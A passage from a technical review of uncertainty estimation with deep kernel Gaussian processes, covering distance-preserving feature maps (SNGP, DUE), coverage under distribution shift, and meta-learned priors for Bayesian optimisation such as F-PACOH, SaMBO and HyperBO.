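The 95% interval for a new measurement is then ±0.81 instead of ±2.06. If the function's value there is unrelated to its values at the training points, the narrower interval contains only 43% of new measurements.

The marginal likelihood is computed only at the training inputs, so training does not directly control where the network places other inputs. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line and placed a point far from both classes on top of one of them. They attributed this to the complexity penalty, using the 2021 argument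 that Wilson and colleagues later disputed.

### A two-sided limit on distances

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed that the feature map $g$ should satisfy

$$L_1\,|x-x'| \;\le\; |g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; L_2\,|x-x'|$$

for every pair of inputs, with $0 < L_1 < L_2$. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the features.

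A residual network can meet both limits. Each of its blocks adds a correction to its input, $x \mapsto x + r(x)$. Suppose the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, with $\alpha < 1$. By the triangle inequality, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. After $B$ blocks,

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B.$$

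If the correction is a weight matrix $W$ followed by an activation function with slope at most 1, then $\alpha$ is at most the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. Spectral normalisation keeps this norm below a chosen limit $c$. At each training step, the program estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W$ and its transpose. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds $c$, the program multiplies $W$ by $c/\hat\lambda$. In a network without residual connections, this would provide only the upper limit on how much distances can change, since a matrix with a small norm can still map every input to nearly the same place.

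The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on $\alpha$. With four blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the constants are 0.06 and 5.1. If the base kernel has a length scale of 1 and a new input is 50 units from both training points in the example, its features are at least 3.1 units from theirs, and the variance stays above 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.95$, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used in their small demonstrations, the constants are 0.000006 and 14.5, and the new input's features could be as little as 0.0003 units from those of a training point. A trained network may distort distances far less than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

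The guarantee depends on the ratio of the two constants, because the base kernel's length scale can undo any uniform rescaling of the features. This ratio is 81 for $\alpha=0.5$ and about 2.3 million for $\alpha=0.95$.

### SNGP

Liu and colleagues built the constraint into a classifier called SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). They argued that if labels outside the training region could follow any pattern, the safest forecast in the worst case is the model's own prediction inside the region and equal probabilities for all classes outside it. The model therefore needs to measure how far an input is from the training data.

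SNGP is a residual network with spectral normalisation and a GP output layer. The GP uses 1,024 random features of the form $\cos(\mathbf{w}^\top g(x) + b)$, whose inner products approximate a squared-exponential kernel. The output weights have Gaussian priors, so for regression SNGP would be another neural linear model. For classification, it uses a Laplace approximation to the posterior over these weights. Each prediction takes one pass through the network.

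Liu and colleagues also trained versions with only the constraint or only the GP layer to find out which part helped. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) repeated the image tests and added one on bacterial DNA. The calibration errors below are average gaps between the model's confidence in its predicted class and its accuracy. The corrupted images have added blur, noise or similar damage.

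| Test | Plain network | Constraint only | GP layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2020 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2022 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, 2020 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, 2022 | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Requests to a chatbot | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

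In 2020, combining the GP layer with the constraint worked clearly better than using either alone. In the 2022 image tests, adding the constraint to the GP layer made no measurable difference, but it still helped on the chatbot requests and the DNA data.

A change in how they set the signal variance may explain part of the difference on images. In 2022 they chose the value with the best log score on held-out data, because an overfitted network makes estimates from the training data unreliable.

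### DUE

Van Amersfoort and colleagues objected to SNGP's random features. In a model with 1,024 output weights, enough data can determine all of them, which leaves little uncertainty about the function anywhere. They showed this in one-dimensional regression with two clusters of training inputs and a gap between −3 and 3. SNGP's interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow there as on the data.

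Their own method, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), keeps the constrained residual network but uses inducing points in feature space and trains on the variational bound. Its interval in the gap was about equally wide for both sizes of data set. In 2022, however, Liu and colleagues reported that on the same type of data, a GP with inducing points did not return to its prior away from the clusters, and its predictions there depended on where the inducing points lay. Random features followed the exact GP more closely, apart from some periodic ripples. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns very large data sets and the second concerns the placement of inducing points.

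To test for feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and checked whether the model was less certain about photographs of house numbers. Their score was the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the constraint raised the score from 0.498 to 0.959 for SVDKL, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for a second deep kernel method, which with the constraint is essentially DUE.

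They called the constraint crucial, but the constrained models also used a wide residual network, while the unconstrained ones used an older design without residual connections. The wide residual network scored 0.932 with an ordinary output layer and no constraint, so the better design may account for much of the improvement.

### Treatment effects

DUE's main regression test was to predict how much a treatment would help a particular child. It used data on about 750 children from the Infant Health and Development Program. The outcomes were simulated, so each child's true treatment effect was known. A second version of the test shifted the inputs between training and testing.

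The model predicts the outcome with treatment, $f_1$, and without it, $f_0$. The estimated effect is the difference between the two means, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_1 - f_0) = v_1 + v_0 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_0).$$

This variance should be large when the training data contain similar children who went untreated but none who were treated. There, $v_0$ might be 0.07 and $v_1$ close to 1. If the two outcomes have little covariance, the standard deviation of the effect would be about 1.03, and the model should refer the child to an expert.

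The network had three layers of 200 units with a spectral limit of 0.95. The treatment indicator was appended to the features after the network, so the constraint did not apply to it. The base kernel was Matérn, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential.

In each of 1,000 random splits, Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed 10% of the test children in the original data and 50% in the shifted data. They chose these children either at random or for having the most uncertain effects, then measured the root-mean-square error on the rest.

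| Method | Shifted, random | Shifted, most uncertain | Original, random | Original, most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression trees (BART) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| Network with dropout (BTARNet) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Another deep kernel method (DKLITE) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Five networks averaged | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. On the original data, removing the most uncertain tenth of the children rather than a random tenth cut its error by 47%. If these averages describe a typical split, that tenth (seven or eight children) accounted for about three-quarters of the squared error, so DUE's uncertainty identified its worst predictions very well.

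The evidence that distance awareness helps is weaker on the shifted data, where it should matter most. Choosing by uncertainty cut DUE's error by 36% and BTARNet's by 45%. DUE still had the lower final error because its predictions were more accurate to begin with.

These scores depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so doubling or halving every error bar would leave the table unchanged. The table therefore provides no evidence about coverage. Van Amersfoort and colleagues addressed coverage with a plot of one randomly chosen run, in which two of BTARNet's 95% intervals missed the true effect. They also did not run DUE without the constraint, and DKLITE can't replace that comparison because it trains its features partly to reconstruct the inputs and differs from DUE in several other ways.

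Test log-likelihood on a random split cannot reveal feature collapse, because the test inputs resemble the training inputs. This limitation applies to all the UCI results described earlier.

### Which distance to preserve

Spectral normalisation preserves ordinary distance between inputs, which may have little to do with the differences that matter for the task. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not the subject, and adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

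Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 that the limits carry over to any well-defined distance in meaning, with looser constants. If a change in meaning is 100 times as large as the change in the input, a lower limit of 0.5 on input distance becomes 0.005 on distance in meaning. The guarantee still holds, but it may be too weak to widen the error bar. They acknowledged that it is looser than what data augmentation can provide, because augmented training examples show the network directly which changes matter. They recommended combining the two.

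In much engineering and scientific regression, the inputs are physical measurements. Distances between them are easier to interpret but still depend on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes differences in that input a thousand times larger, so users need to put inputs on comparable scales first.

The lower limit also stops the network from discarding an irrelevant input. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, a GP with adjustable length scales learned to ignore random inputs. A network with a strict lower limit must still respond to them, so a large enough change in an irrelevant input may widen the interval for no reason. In Calandra and colleagues' step-function experiment, such a network would also have widened the error bars over the flat regions far from the data, where narrow ones were correct.

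Strict preservation is also impossible when the network reduces the number of dimensions, as in the 2016 regression experiments. In 2022, Liu and colleagues called it "both impossible and likely undesirable" for this reason. They treated $c$ as a setting to tune on validation data, balancing flexibility against preserved distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the lowest $c$ that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, about 3 for CIFAR-10. The theorem's lower bound requires $\alpha$ below 1, so it no longer applies at $c=3$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, and that the steps that shrink the image inside the network also break the condition.

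Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they can show whether a limit harms accuracy, but not whether it is tight enough to widen the error bars on unfamiliar inputs.

### Gradual shift

Recognising that a photograph of a house number is unlike the training data is easier than judging how far to trust a prediction as conditions slowly get worse. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested SNGP and other methods that need only one pass through a network in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). They corrupted images at five levels of severity. They also trained a model on simulated midday driving scenes and tested it as the sun set and the rain increased.

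By "calibration" they meant something weaker than correct probabilities. Their score is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, with 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
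| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but it measures uncertainty by how rare an input's features are, without using the prediction. It did worse than chance in the driving scenes, so preserving distances is not enough. On the corrupted photographs, SNGP did better than the plain network but worse than dropout and the ensemble, which both need several passes. In the driving scenes, SNGP scored slightly lower than the plain network, although Postels and colleagues wrote that SNGP consistently did better.

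They also tested constraints of different strengths on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. A stronger constraint did not reliably improve the uncertainty, which they attributed to ordinary distance being a poor measure for images. The experiment used a small fully connected network. If that network had no residual connections, spectral normalisation would have imposed only the upper limit, and the test would provide little evidence about the two-sided condition.

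Postels and colleagues left out DUE, expecting it to add little to the SNGP results, and tested no regression. Liu and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable results for SNGP under corruption, though not as a direct reply. On corrupted CIFAR-100, SNGP's calibration error was 0.060, against 0.146 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. The two papers' results can both hold, because calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy, while Postels and colleagues scored only how well uncertainty ranked the predictions. Averaging several SNGP models improved most results further, which suggests that the constraint does not remove uncertainty about the features.

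### Deep kernels in regression since 2025

Researchers have since used the bi-Lipschitz constraint in new kinds of regression, but they have done less to test whether it improves the error bars. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a deep kernel with this constraint and two layers of 32 units. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the results of its actions and explores where those predictions are uncertain. Feature collapse would lead the program to leave unfamiliar situations unexplored.

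*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* extends the approach to thousands of related outputs, such as climate readings at many places. Each output $p$ gets a learned vector $\mathbf{h}_p$, and one network takes the input and this vector together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_p(x),\, f_{p'}(x')\big) = k_0\big(g(x,\mathbf{h}_p),\, g(x',\mathbf{h}_{p'})\big).$$

Two outputs with similar vectors therefore have similar functions. The network has about five layers of ten units, with residual connections and spectral normalisation. On problems with more than 10,000 outputs, the method was more accurate and took less computation than other multi-output GPs. The paper gives the upper bound, $(1+c)^L$ for $L$ layers, and reports that choosing a suitable limit $c$ improved predictions on new data. The upper bound makes the learned function smoother, which would be expected to improve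 generalisation. Wider error bars far from the data depend on the lower bound, which needs $c$ below 1.

When many related tasks are available, the training objective may discourage feature collapse without any constraint. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* describes training a deep kernel to predict held-out points in each task, using the function's covariance without the noise term. If the features collapse, this covariance is almost singular and small errors are penalized heavily. If the objective included noise, a large fitted noise variance could hide the collapse. The paper presents this explanation as speculative, and it would apply only to inputs like those in the training tasks.

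Direct measurements of coverage under shift are rare. *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports them for two versions of a Bayesian deep-kernel network. Their 95% intervals contained 86.1% and 87.3% of outcomes when the test inputs resembled the training inputs, and 68.5% and 70.3% after the inputs shifted. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide before the shift and 1.9 times as wide after it to contain 95% of outcomes.

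Stacking GPs in layers does not avoid the problem either. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025), the calibration errors of two such models on a protein data set rose as the distribution shift grew, while an ensemble's stayed near 0.11.

Even a GP on raw inputs is an imperfect standard. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods, including GPs, on seven engineering data sets. It tested each method on a random split, a mild shift in which the test inputs still overlapped the training inputs, and a hard shift. In five data sets the hard shift was pure extrapolation, such as predicting for concrete older than any in the training data. Under the hard shift, average coverage of the 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always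 gave an interval. Coverage also fell for conformal methods, which adjust intervals using held-out errors.

GPs sometimes reached full coverage, but by giving intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the outputs. Choosing the kernel on the training data changed their coverage under the hard shift by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. Preserving distances in a deep kernel can at best restore this GP behaviour.

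### Changes that the inputs do not reveal

In the other two data sets, Lawal and colleagues changed the operating regime. A model of jet-engine life was tested on a new type of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before winter remained in use into winter. Such cases can combine two kinds of shift. Winter temperatures outside the training range are new inputs, and a kernel that preserves distances can widen the intervals there. If the sensor also responds differently to the same air at the same temperature, the intervals will not reflect that change, as with the drifting sensor described earlier.

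The two-point example shows how large the resulting error can be. At the first training input, the variance of $f$ is 0.07 and the 95% interval for a new measurement is justifiably narrow, at ±0.81. If the function then shifts up by 1 at that input, the interval stays the same but contains only about 33% of new measurements. A perfect distance-preserving map would give the same result, because the new input is identical to a training input. The user can discover the change only by measuring new outputs and comparing them with the predictions.

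## Learned priors in Bayesian optimisation, 2021 to 2026

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the highest output when each measurement takes a lot of time or money, such as when tuning a laser or choosing the learning rate for a large neural network. After each measurement, the program updates a GP and scores every candidate input. A common score is the upper confidence bound, for example the predicted value plus two standard deviations. The program then measures the input with the highest score, so it favours inputs with high predicted values or high uncertainty.

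The error bars affect which input the program measures next. Suppose it scores each input by adding two standard deviations to the predicted value. Input A has a predicted value of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it scores 1.1. A distant input B has a predicted value of 0.6 but a true value of 1.5. With a realistic standard deviation of 0.5, B scores 1.6 and the program tries it. If the model underestimates the standard deviation as 0.1, B scores only 0.8 and the program stays near A. As long as the prior is fixed, more measurements cannot raise the standard deviation at B, so the program may never try B and reveal the error. Good average coverage doesn't help if the intervals are too narrow around the best input, whereas intervals that are too wide only waste measurements.

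Many users have data from earlier searches on similar tasks. *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) explains that putting all of it into one GP doesn't work, because a GP gives one distribution per input and two tasks can have different outputs at the same input. Learning a prior from the tasks avoids this problem. But earlier searches concentrated on promising inputs, so they provide little data on the rest of the domain.

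### F-PACOH

Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, found that PACOH priors could be grossly overconfident far from the data. PACOH's hyper-prior favours small network weights, and it is hard to tell what these imply for predictions where there are no data. Their method, F-PACOH, instead compares the learned prior with a hyper-prior over functions, which is a plain GP with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel.

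At each training step, the program draws 20 measurement points for each task, ten from the task's own inputs and ten uniformly from the whole domain. At these points, the learned prior is a Gaussian with mean $\mathbf{m}_\phi$ and covariance $K_\phi$, and the plain GP is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $K_0$. The divergence between them has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac12\Big(\operatorname{tr}(K_0^{-1}K_\phi) + \mathbf{m}_\phi^\top K_0^{-1}\mathbf{m}_\phi - 20 + \ln\frac{|K_0|}{|K_\phi|}\Big).$$

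With $T$ tasks and $n_i$ points in task $i$, training minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big[-\frac{1}{n_i}\ln p(\mathbf{y}_i\mid X_i,\phi) + \Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{Tn_i}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}_i]\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the random measurement points. The first part fits the tasks, and the second pulls the prior towards the plain GP everywhere in the domain, including places where no task has data.

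This penalty penalises a mean function that strays from zero and feature collapse away from the training inputs, which the marginal likelihood does not. If two measurement points are uncorrelated under the plain GP but have a correlation of 0.99 under the learned prior, the divergence is 1.96, and it goes to infinity as the correlation approaches one.

However, the penalty is much smaller for narrow error bars than for wide ones. At a single point where the plain GP has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 1.8 for a learned standard deviation of 0.1 and 47 for one of 10. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence would swap these values. The original order can still work, because the marginal likelihood does little to narrow the intervals where there are no data.

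The weight on the divergence comes from the PACOH bound. With ten points per task, the weight is 0.33 for ten tasks and 0.10 for 100. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues considered this conservative and multiplied it by a factor between 0.0001 and 0.5, tuned on three validation tasks. The exact divergence between two processes is the largest value over all finite sets of points, but the method uses an average over random sets, which can be much smaller. The method is therefore based on the bound but not covered by its guarantee.

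Each pass over the tasks takes on the order of $T(n^3 + L^3)$ operations, where $n$ is the largest number of points in a task and $L = 20$ is the number of measurement points. For tasks with 100 points, the $L^3$ term is small compared with $n^3$. The number of input dimensions is a more serious limit. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues did not expect the method to work well above about 50 dimensions, because uniform random points cover such a space too thinly. A 50-dimensional cube has about $10^{15}$ corners, and each task gets ten random points per step.

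### Calibration and regret

The first experiment used one-dimensional functions made of three bumps with random heights and positions. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues trained the priors on ten points from each of ten tasks, collected by running Bayesian optimisation with a plain GP. They checked how much of each new function fell inside the predicted intervals, at many confidence levels and after one or eight observations. The plain GP was consistently underconfident. PACOH was badly overconfident, with intervals that narrowed across the whole domain after a few observations and mostly missed the true function. F-PACOH was close to calibrated at every level.

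The comparison used PACOH with a single set of weights. Averaging ten sets had improved PACOH's calibration on real data, so the full method might have done better here.

An appendix gives calibration errors for six harder problems. Three are the standard test functions Branin, Camelback and Hartmann, with randomised coefficients. The other three involve tuning the settings of a machine-learning program (regularised linear models, decision trees or boosted trees) for a new data set. The "simple learned GP" has a constant mean and a squared-exponential kernel fitted to the same past tasks, with no neural network. Higher log-likelihoods are better.

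| Problem | Inputs | Calibration error, plain GP | Simple learned GP | PACOH | F-PACOH | Log-likelihood, simple learned GP | F-PACOH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.105 | 0.095 | −3.74 | −1.85 |
| Camelback | 2 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Linear models | 2 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.124 | 1.41 | 1.69 |
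| Decision trees | 4 | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.151 | 0.125 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 0.182 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 1.59 | 1.05 |

F-PACOH had a lower calibration error than PACOH on all six problems, and on four of them it had the lowest error of the six methods tested. On Hartmann, a linear model on learned features had a slightly lower error (0.044), and on the linear-models problem F-PACOH was no better than the plain GP. The gap between PACOH and F-PACOH is much smaller on these six problems than in the one-dimensional plots, and PACOH had a lower error than the plain GP on four of them. The simple learned GP had a clearly better log-likelihood than F-PACOH on the Camelback and boosted-trees problems, so neural networks did not always improve the predictions.

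It is unclear how much of each domain these errors cover. According to the appendix text, the test points came from earlier optimisation runs, but the caption mentions uniform sampling.

The differences were larger in the searches. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues ran each method on ten new functions and repeated the whole process, including training, with 25 random seeds. They measured simple regret, the gap between the function's maximum and the best value found so far. PACOH and the other priors learned from tasks, except F-PACOH, found fairly good inputs within a few steps and then stopped improving. F-PACOH also started fast but kept improving, and reached the lowest regret on all six problems. The simple learned GP stalled even on boosted trees, where its log-likelihood was better than F-PACOH's, so average scores on test points are evidently a poor guide to how a search will go.

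A harder version of the experiment started with no past data. The program ran ten searches of 20 steps each, one after another, and retrained the prior after every search on all the data so far. An overconfident prior can do lasting damage here because it limits the data available to train the next one. Most of the learned priors failed to beat the plain GP consistently by the end of a search, but F-PACOH found better solutions as it gathered more tasks.

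### Safety constraints

In some searches a single bad measurement can break the equipment. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied problems where an unknown quantity $q(x)$, such as a robot's vibration, must never rise above zero. Safe methods fit a second GP to $q$ and only try inputs where

$$\mu_q(x) + \beta\,\sigma_q(x) < 0,$$

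with $\beta$ set by the required confidence. If $\sigma_q$ is too small, the program will try unsafe inputs. If it is too large, the program can hardly move from its starting point.

F-PACOH falls back on the plain GP where there are no data, so the plain GP must be safe. Users had usually set its length scale and variance by hand, but Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues chose them using past tasks. For each task, they conditioned the GP on the first $t$ points, checked its intervals on the remaining points, and repeated this for every $t$. They required coverage to reach the stated level at each of 20 levels between 80% and 100%. Among the settings that passed, they chose the one with the smallest average standard deviation. This follows Gneiting and colleagues' advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, except that coverage may exceed the stated level.

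Each check requires many GP fits, so the method uses a search that needs few checks. A smaller variance makes the intervals narrower. A longer length scale usually does too, but this is an empirical regularity that can fail when the variance is small. If one setting fails, the program can rule out every setting with both a longer length scale and a smaller variance. If one passes, the program can skip those with a shorter length scale and a larger variance, because their intervals would only be wider. Locating the best setting to within a sixteenth of the range takes at most 81 checks, compared with 289 for a grid. In practice, about 20 checks came very close to the best setting.

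The tests of the full method, SaMBO, covered two families of synthetic functions and a simulated robot for inspecting silicon wafers. For the robot, SaMBO tuned three controller settings to reduce position error while limiting vibration. The tasks were movements of 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, and SaMBO learned its prior from 20 past tasks of 400 points each. It got close to the best safe settings much faster than the same search algorithms with a plain GP, and no run broke a constraint. The plain GPs used the length scales and variances from the new selection procedure, so the extra speed came from the learned prior.

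The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. Each method ran on at least four new tasks with five seeds each. If 20 independent runs are all safe, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues warn that the method may fail to ensure safety when past data are too few or the new task differs systematically from the old ones. The past data in these experiments can't settle this because they contained only safe measurements.

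### HyperBO

*Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) uses no hyper-prior and relies on much more data per task. Its method, HyperBO, assumes that past functions and the new one are independent draws from the same unknown GP. It fits a neural-network mean function and a deep kernel to the past functions, then keeps this prior fixed during the new search.

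Keeping the learned prior fixed avoids training a model on data that it selected, which *Pre-training helps Bayesian optimization too* (2022), a shorter account of HyperBO, calls a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Wang and colleagues give an example in which a GP was fitted to three observations of a new function. Its negative log-likelihood on those points, where lower is better, was 2.4, compared with 3.1 for a prior learned from three other functions. On 200 points of the same function, however, the fitted GP scored 1,133 and the learned prior −245. The fitted GP's intervals missed much of the function, even though priors constrained its hyperparameters.

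HyperBO has two training objectives. One is the average negative log marginal likelihood over tasks, the same objective that Fortuin and colleagues used. The other needs tasks that share the same inputs. It computes the sample mean $\tilde{\mathbf{m}}$ and sample covariance $\tilde C$ of the outputs across tasks, and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\tilde{\mathbf{m}},\tilde C)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m},C)\big],$$

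where $\mathbf{m}$ and $C$ are the model's mean and covariance at those inputs. If $\tilde C$ is invertible, the two objectives differ only by a constant on the same data. They can part ways when there are fewer tasks than shared inputs, because the second objective then compares the distributions only along directions in which the tasks vary.

For training data, Wang and colleagues built PD1, a collection of about 50,000 neural-network training runs on 24 tasks. Each task combines a data set, a network and a batch size, and each run uses different values of four settings that control the learning rate and momentum. The runs took about 12,000 machine-days. The team also used HPO-B, a public collection of about six million evaluations of older machine-learning methods.

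The PD1 tests excluded every past task that used the same data set as the new one. For most tasks, HyperBO needed on average at most a third as many steps to match the best result of the strongest competing method. On HPO-B it needed at most a tenth as many. The final differences were often small. For an image classifier with 100 classes, the best error after 100 steps was 20.5% with HyperBO and 20.8% with a GP whose hyperparameters had hand-tuned priors. On HPO-B, a version with a mean of zero instead of a learned mean function took six times as many steps. The learned mean function helped most in the first steps, which agrees with the earlier finding that a mean function matters most when data are scarce.

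HyperBO needs a lot of past data to beat a hand-tuned GP. With only four points per past task, every method that learned from those tasks did worse than the GP. One version of HyperBO needed about 100 points per task to do better, and the other about 200. Both also needed around 18 tasks.

### Variance that shrinks too fast

Wang and colleagues proved that error bars from a learned prior can get worse as a search goes on. They considered the simple case described earlier, in which all tasks share one finite set of inputs and the prior can take any mean and covariance. With $T$ past tasks, the predictive variance at step $t$ averages

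$$\frac{T-t}{T}\times\text{the correct variance}.$$

With 50 tasks, the variance is only 2% too small at the first step, which is the shortfall described earlier. By step 40, it is a fifth of what it should be, and a 95% interval would contain only about 62% of outcomes even if the prediction were centred correctly. Each new observation uses up some of the information that the tasks gave about the covariance, much as the fitted coefficients did in the earlier regression example. Multiplying the variance by $T/(T-t)$ corrects it on average.

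This problem is smaller for a kernel with fewer adjustable parts. In the three-observation example, three past functions were enough because each had 200 points and the kernel depended only on the distance between inputs. The PD1 searches ran for 100 steps with at most 23 past tasks, far outside the theorem's conditions, so their success must depend on the limited flexibility of the networks. Wang and colleagues judged those searches by regret, which does not measure whether the intervals were right.

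Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, dropped the neural networks and estimated the prior's mean and covariance directly at a set of reference inputs. If past tasks have different inputs, their algorithm alternates between estimating each task's missing values and updating the mean and covariance. Predictions elsewhere come from interpolation, so the weights and the variance both vanish far from every reference input, as they can with inducing points. Their remedy is to interpolate only the difference between the learned covariance $\Sigma$ and that of a plain kernel $k_0$:

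$$k(x,x') = k_0(x,x') + \mathbf{w}(x)^\top(\Sigma - K_0)\,\mathbf{w}(x').$$

When the weights $\mathbf{w}$ fall to zero, only the plain kernel remains. This formula guarantees that behaviour, whereas F-PACOH encourages it with a penalty. Lin, Ament and colleagues tested the method on forecasting and on predicting how neural networks improve during training, but not on Bayesian optimisation. With few past tasks, the shrinking variance should affect their estimate too, at least near the reference inputs.

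### When the new task is different

Using data from earlier tasks can make a search perform worse than using data from the current task alone. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) calls this "negative transfer" and notes that the term has no rigorous definition.

One PD1 task may show how overconfidence limits a search. The new task was to train a classifier for photographs of house numbers with a batch size of 1,024, and the learned priors fitted its data unusually badly. Three versions of HyperBO all ended at an error of 4.07% with almost no variation between seeds, while an ensemble of neural networks that kept retraining during the search reached 3.89%. Overconfidence would be expected to make the searches stop at the same value every time, although a misleading mean function could do the same.

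Wang and colleagues found that in some of HPO-B's 16 groups of tasks, priors that fitted the past tasks better tended to give worse searches. They found a plausible cause in two of these groups, where a few past functions were completely flat (2 of 54 and 4 of 56) but none of the new functions were. A flat function has the highest likelihood under a prior with almost no variance, so a few of them could make the error bars too narrow for the other functions. HyperBO still performed competitively in both groups.

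A more direct approach is to model the difference between the old task and the new one. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer*, write the new function as the old one plus a difference, and give each its own GP. The variance for the new function is then

$$\sigma_{\text{old}}^2(x) + \sigma_{\text{difference}}^2(x),$$

so even unlimited data on the old task leave the uncertainty about the difference. They prove that after $t$ steps, with $N$ old measurements, the total regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{t\,(t/N+\gamma)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the difference. Without the old data, the bound has the corresponding quantity for the whole function instead, which is much larger if the tasks are similar. The method, DeltaBO, beat its competitors on synthetic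 functions and on tuning tasks. But the user has to choose the kernel for the difference, and a kernel that makes the difference too small or too smooth brings the overconfidence back.

Other methods estimate how closely the tasks are related, which is difficult with few measurements. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives two reasons. Rescaling each task's data by its own sample mean and spread adds noise to the estimated correlation between tasks, and a small sample contains limited information about that correlation, especially if the tasks have no inputs in common. The paper's remedies include ruling out negative correlations and measuring the new task at the same inputs as the old one. These remedies brought performance back to the level of a search without past data on simple problems, where one task was a shifted and rescaled copy of another, but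 transfer often still failed on harder problems.

Choosing which past tasks to use also helps. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) tests this in simulations where a program learns to make decisions from recorded data. Keeping only the past tasks that helped predict the new one gave lower average error than using all of them or none. It made serious negative transfer rarer and milder, but some runs still did worse than they would have without past data. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* lists as an open problem the need for principled rules on when to ignore past tasks altogether.

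## Training deep kernels on small data sets, 2022 to 2026

In chemistry and engineering, each label often requires an experiment, so a data set may have only tens or hundreds of labels. That is usually enough to fit the three or four hyperparameters of an ordinary kernel, but a deep kernel also has thousands of network weights. Some researchers still fit every weight to the small data set but change the training objective. Others learn most of the weights from related tasks or take them from a large pretrained model, and fit only the rest to the small data set.

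### Scoring only the later predictions

As described earlier, the marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, each of one output given the outputs before it:

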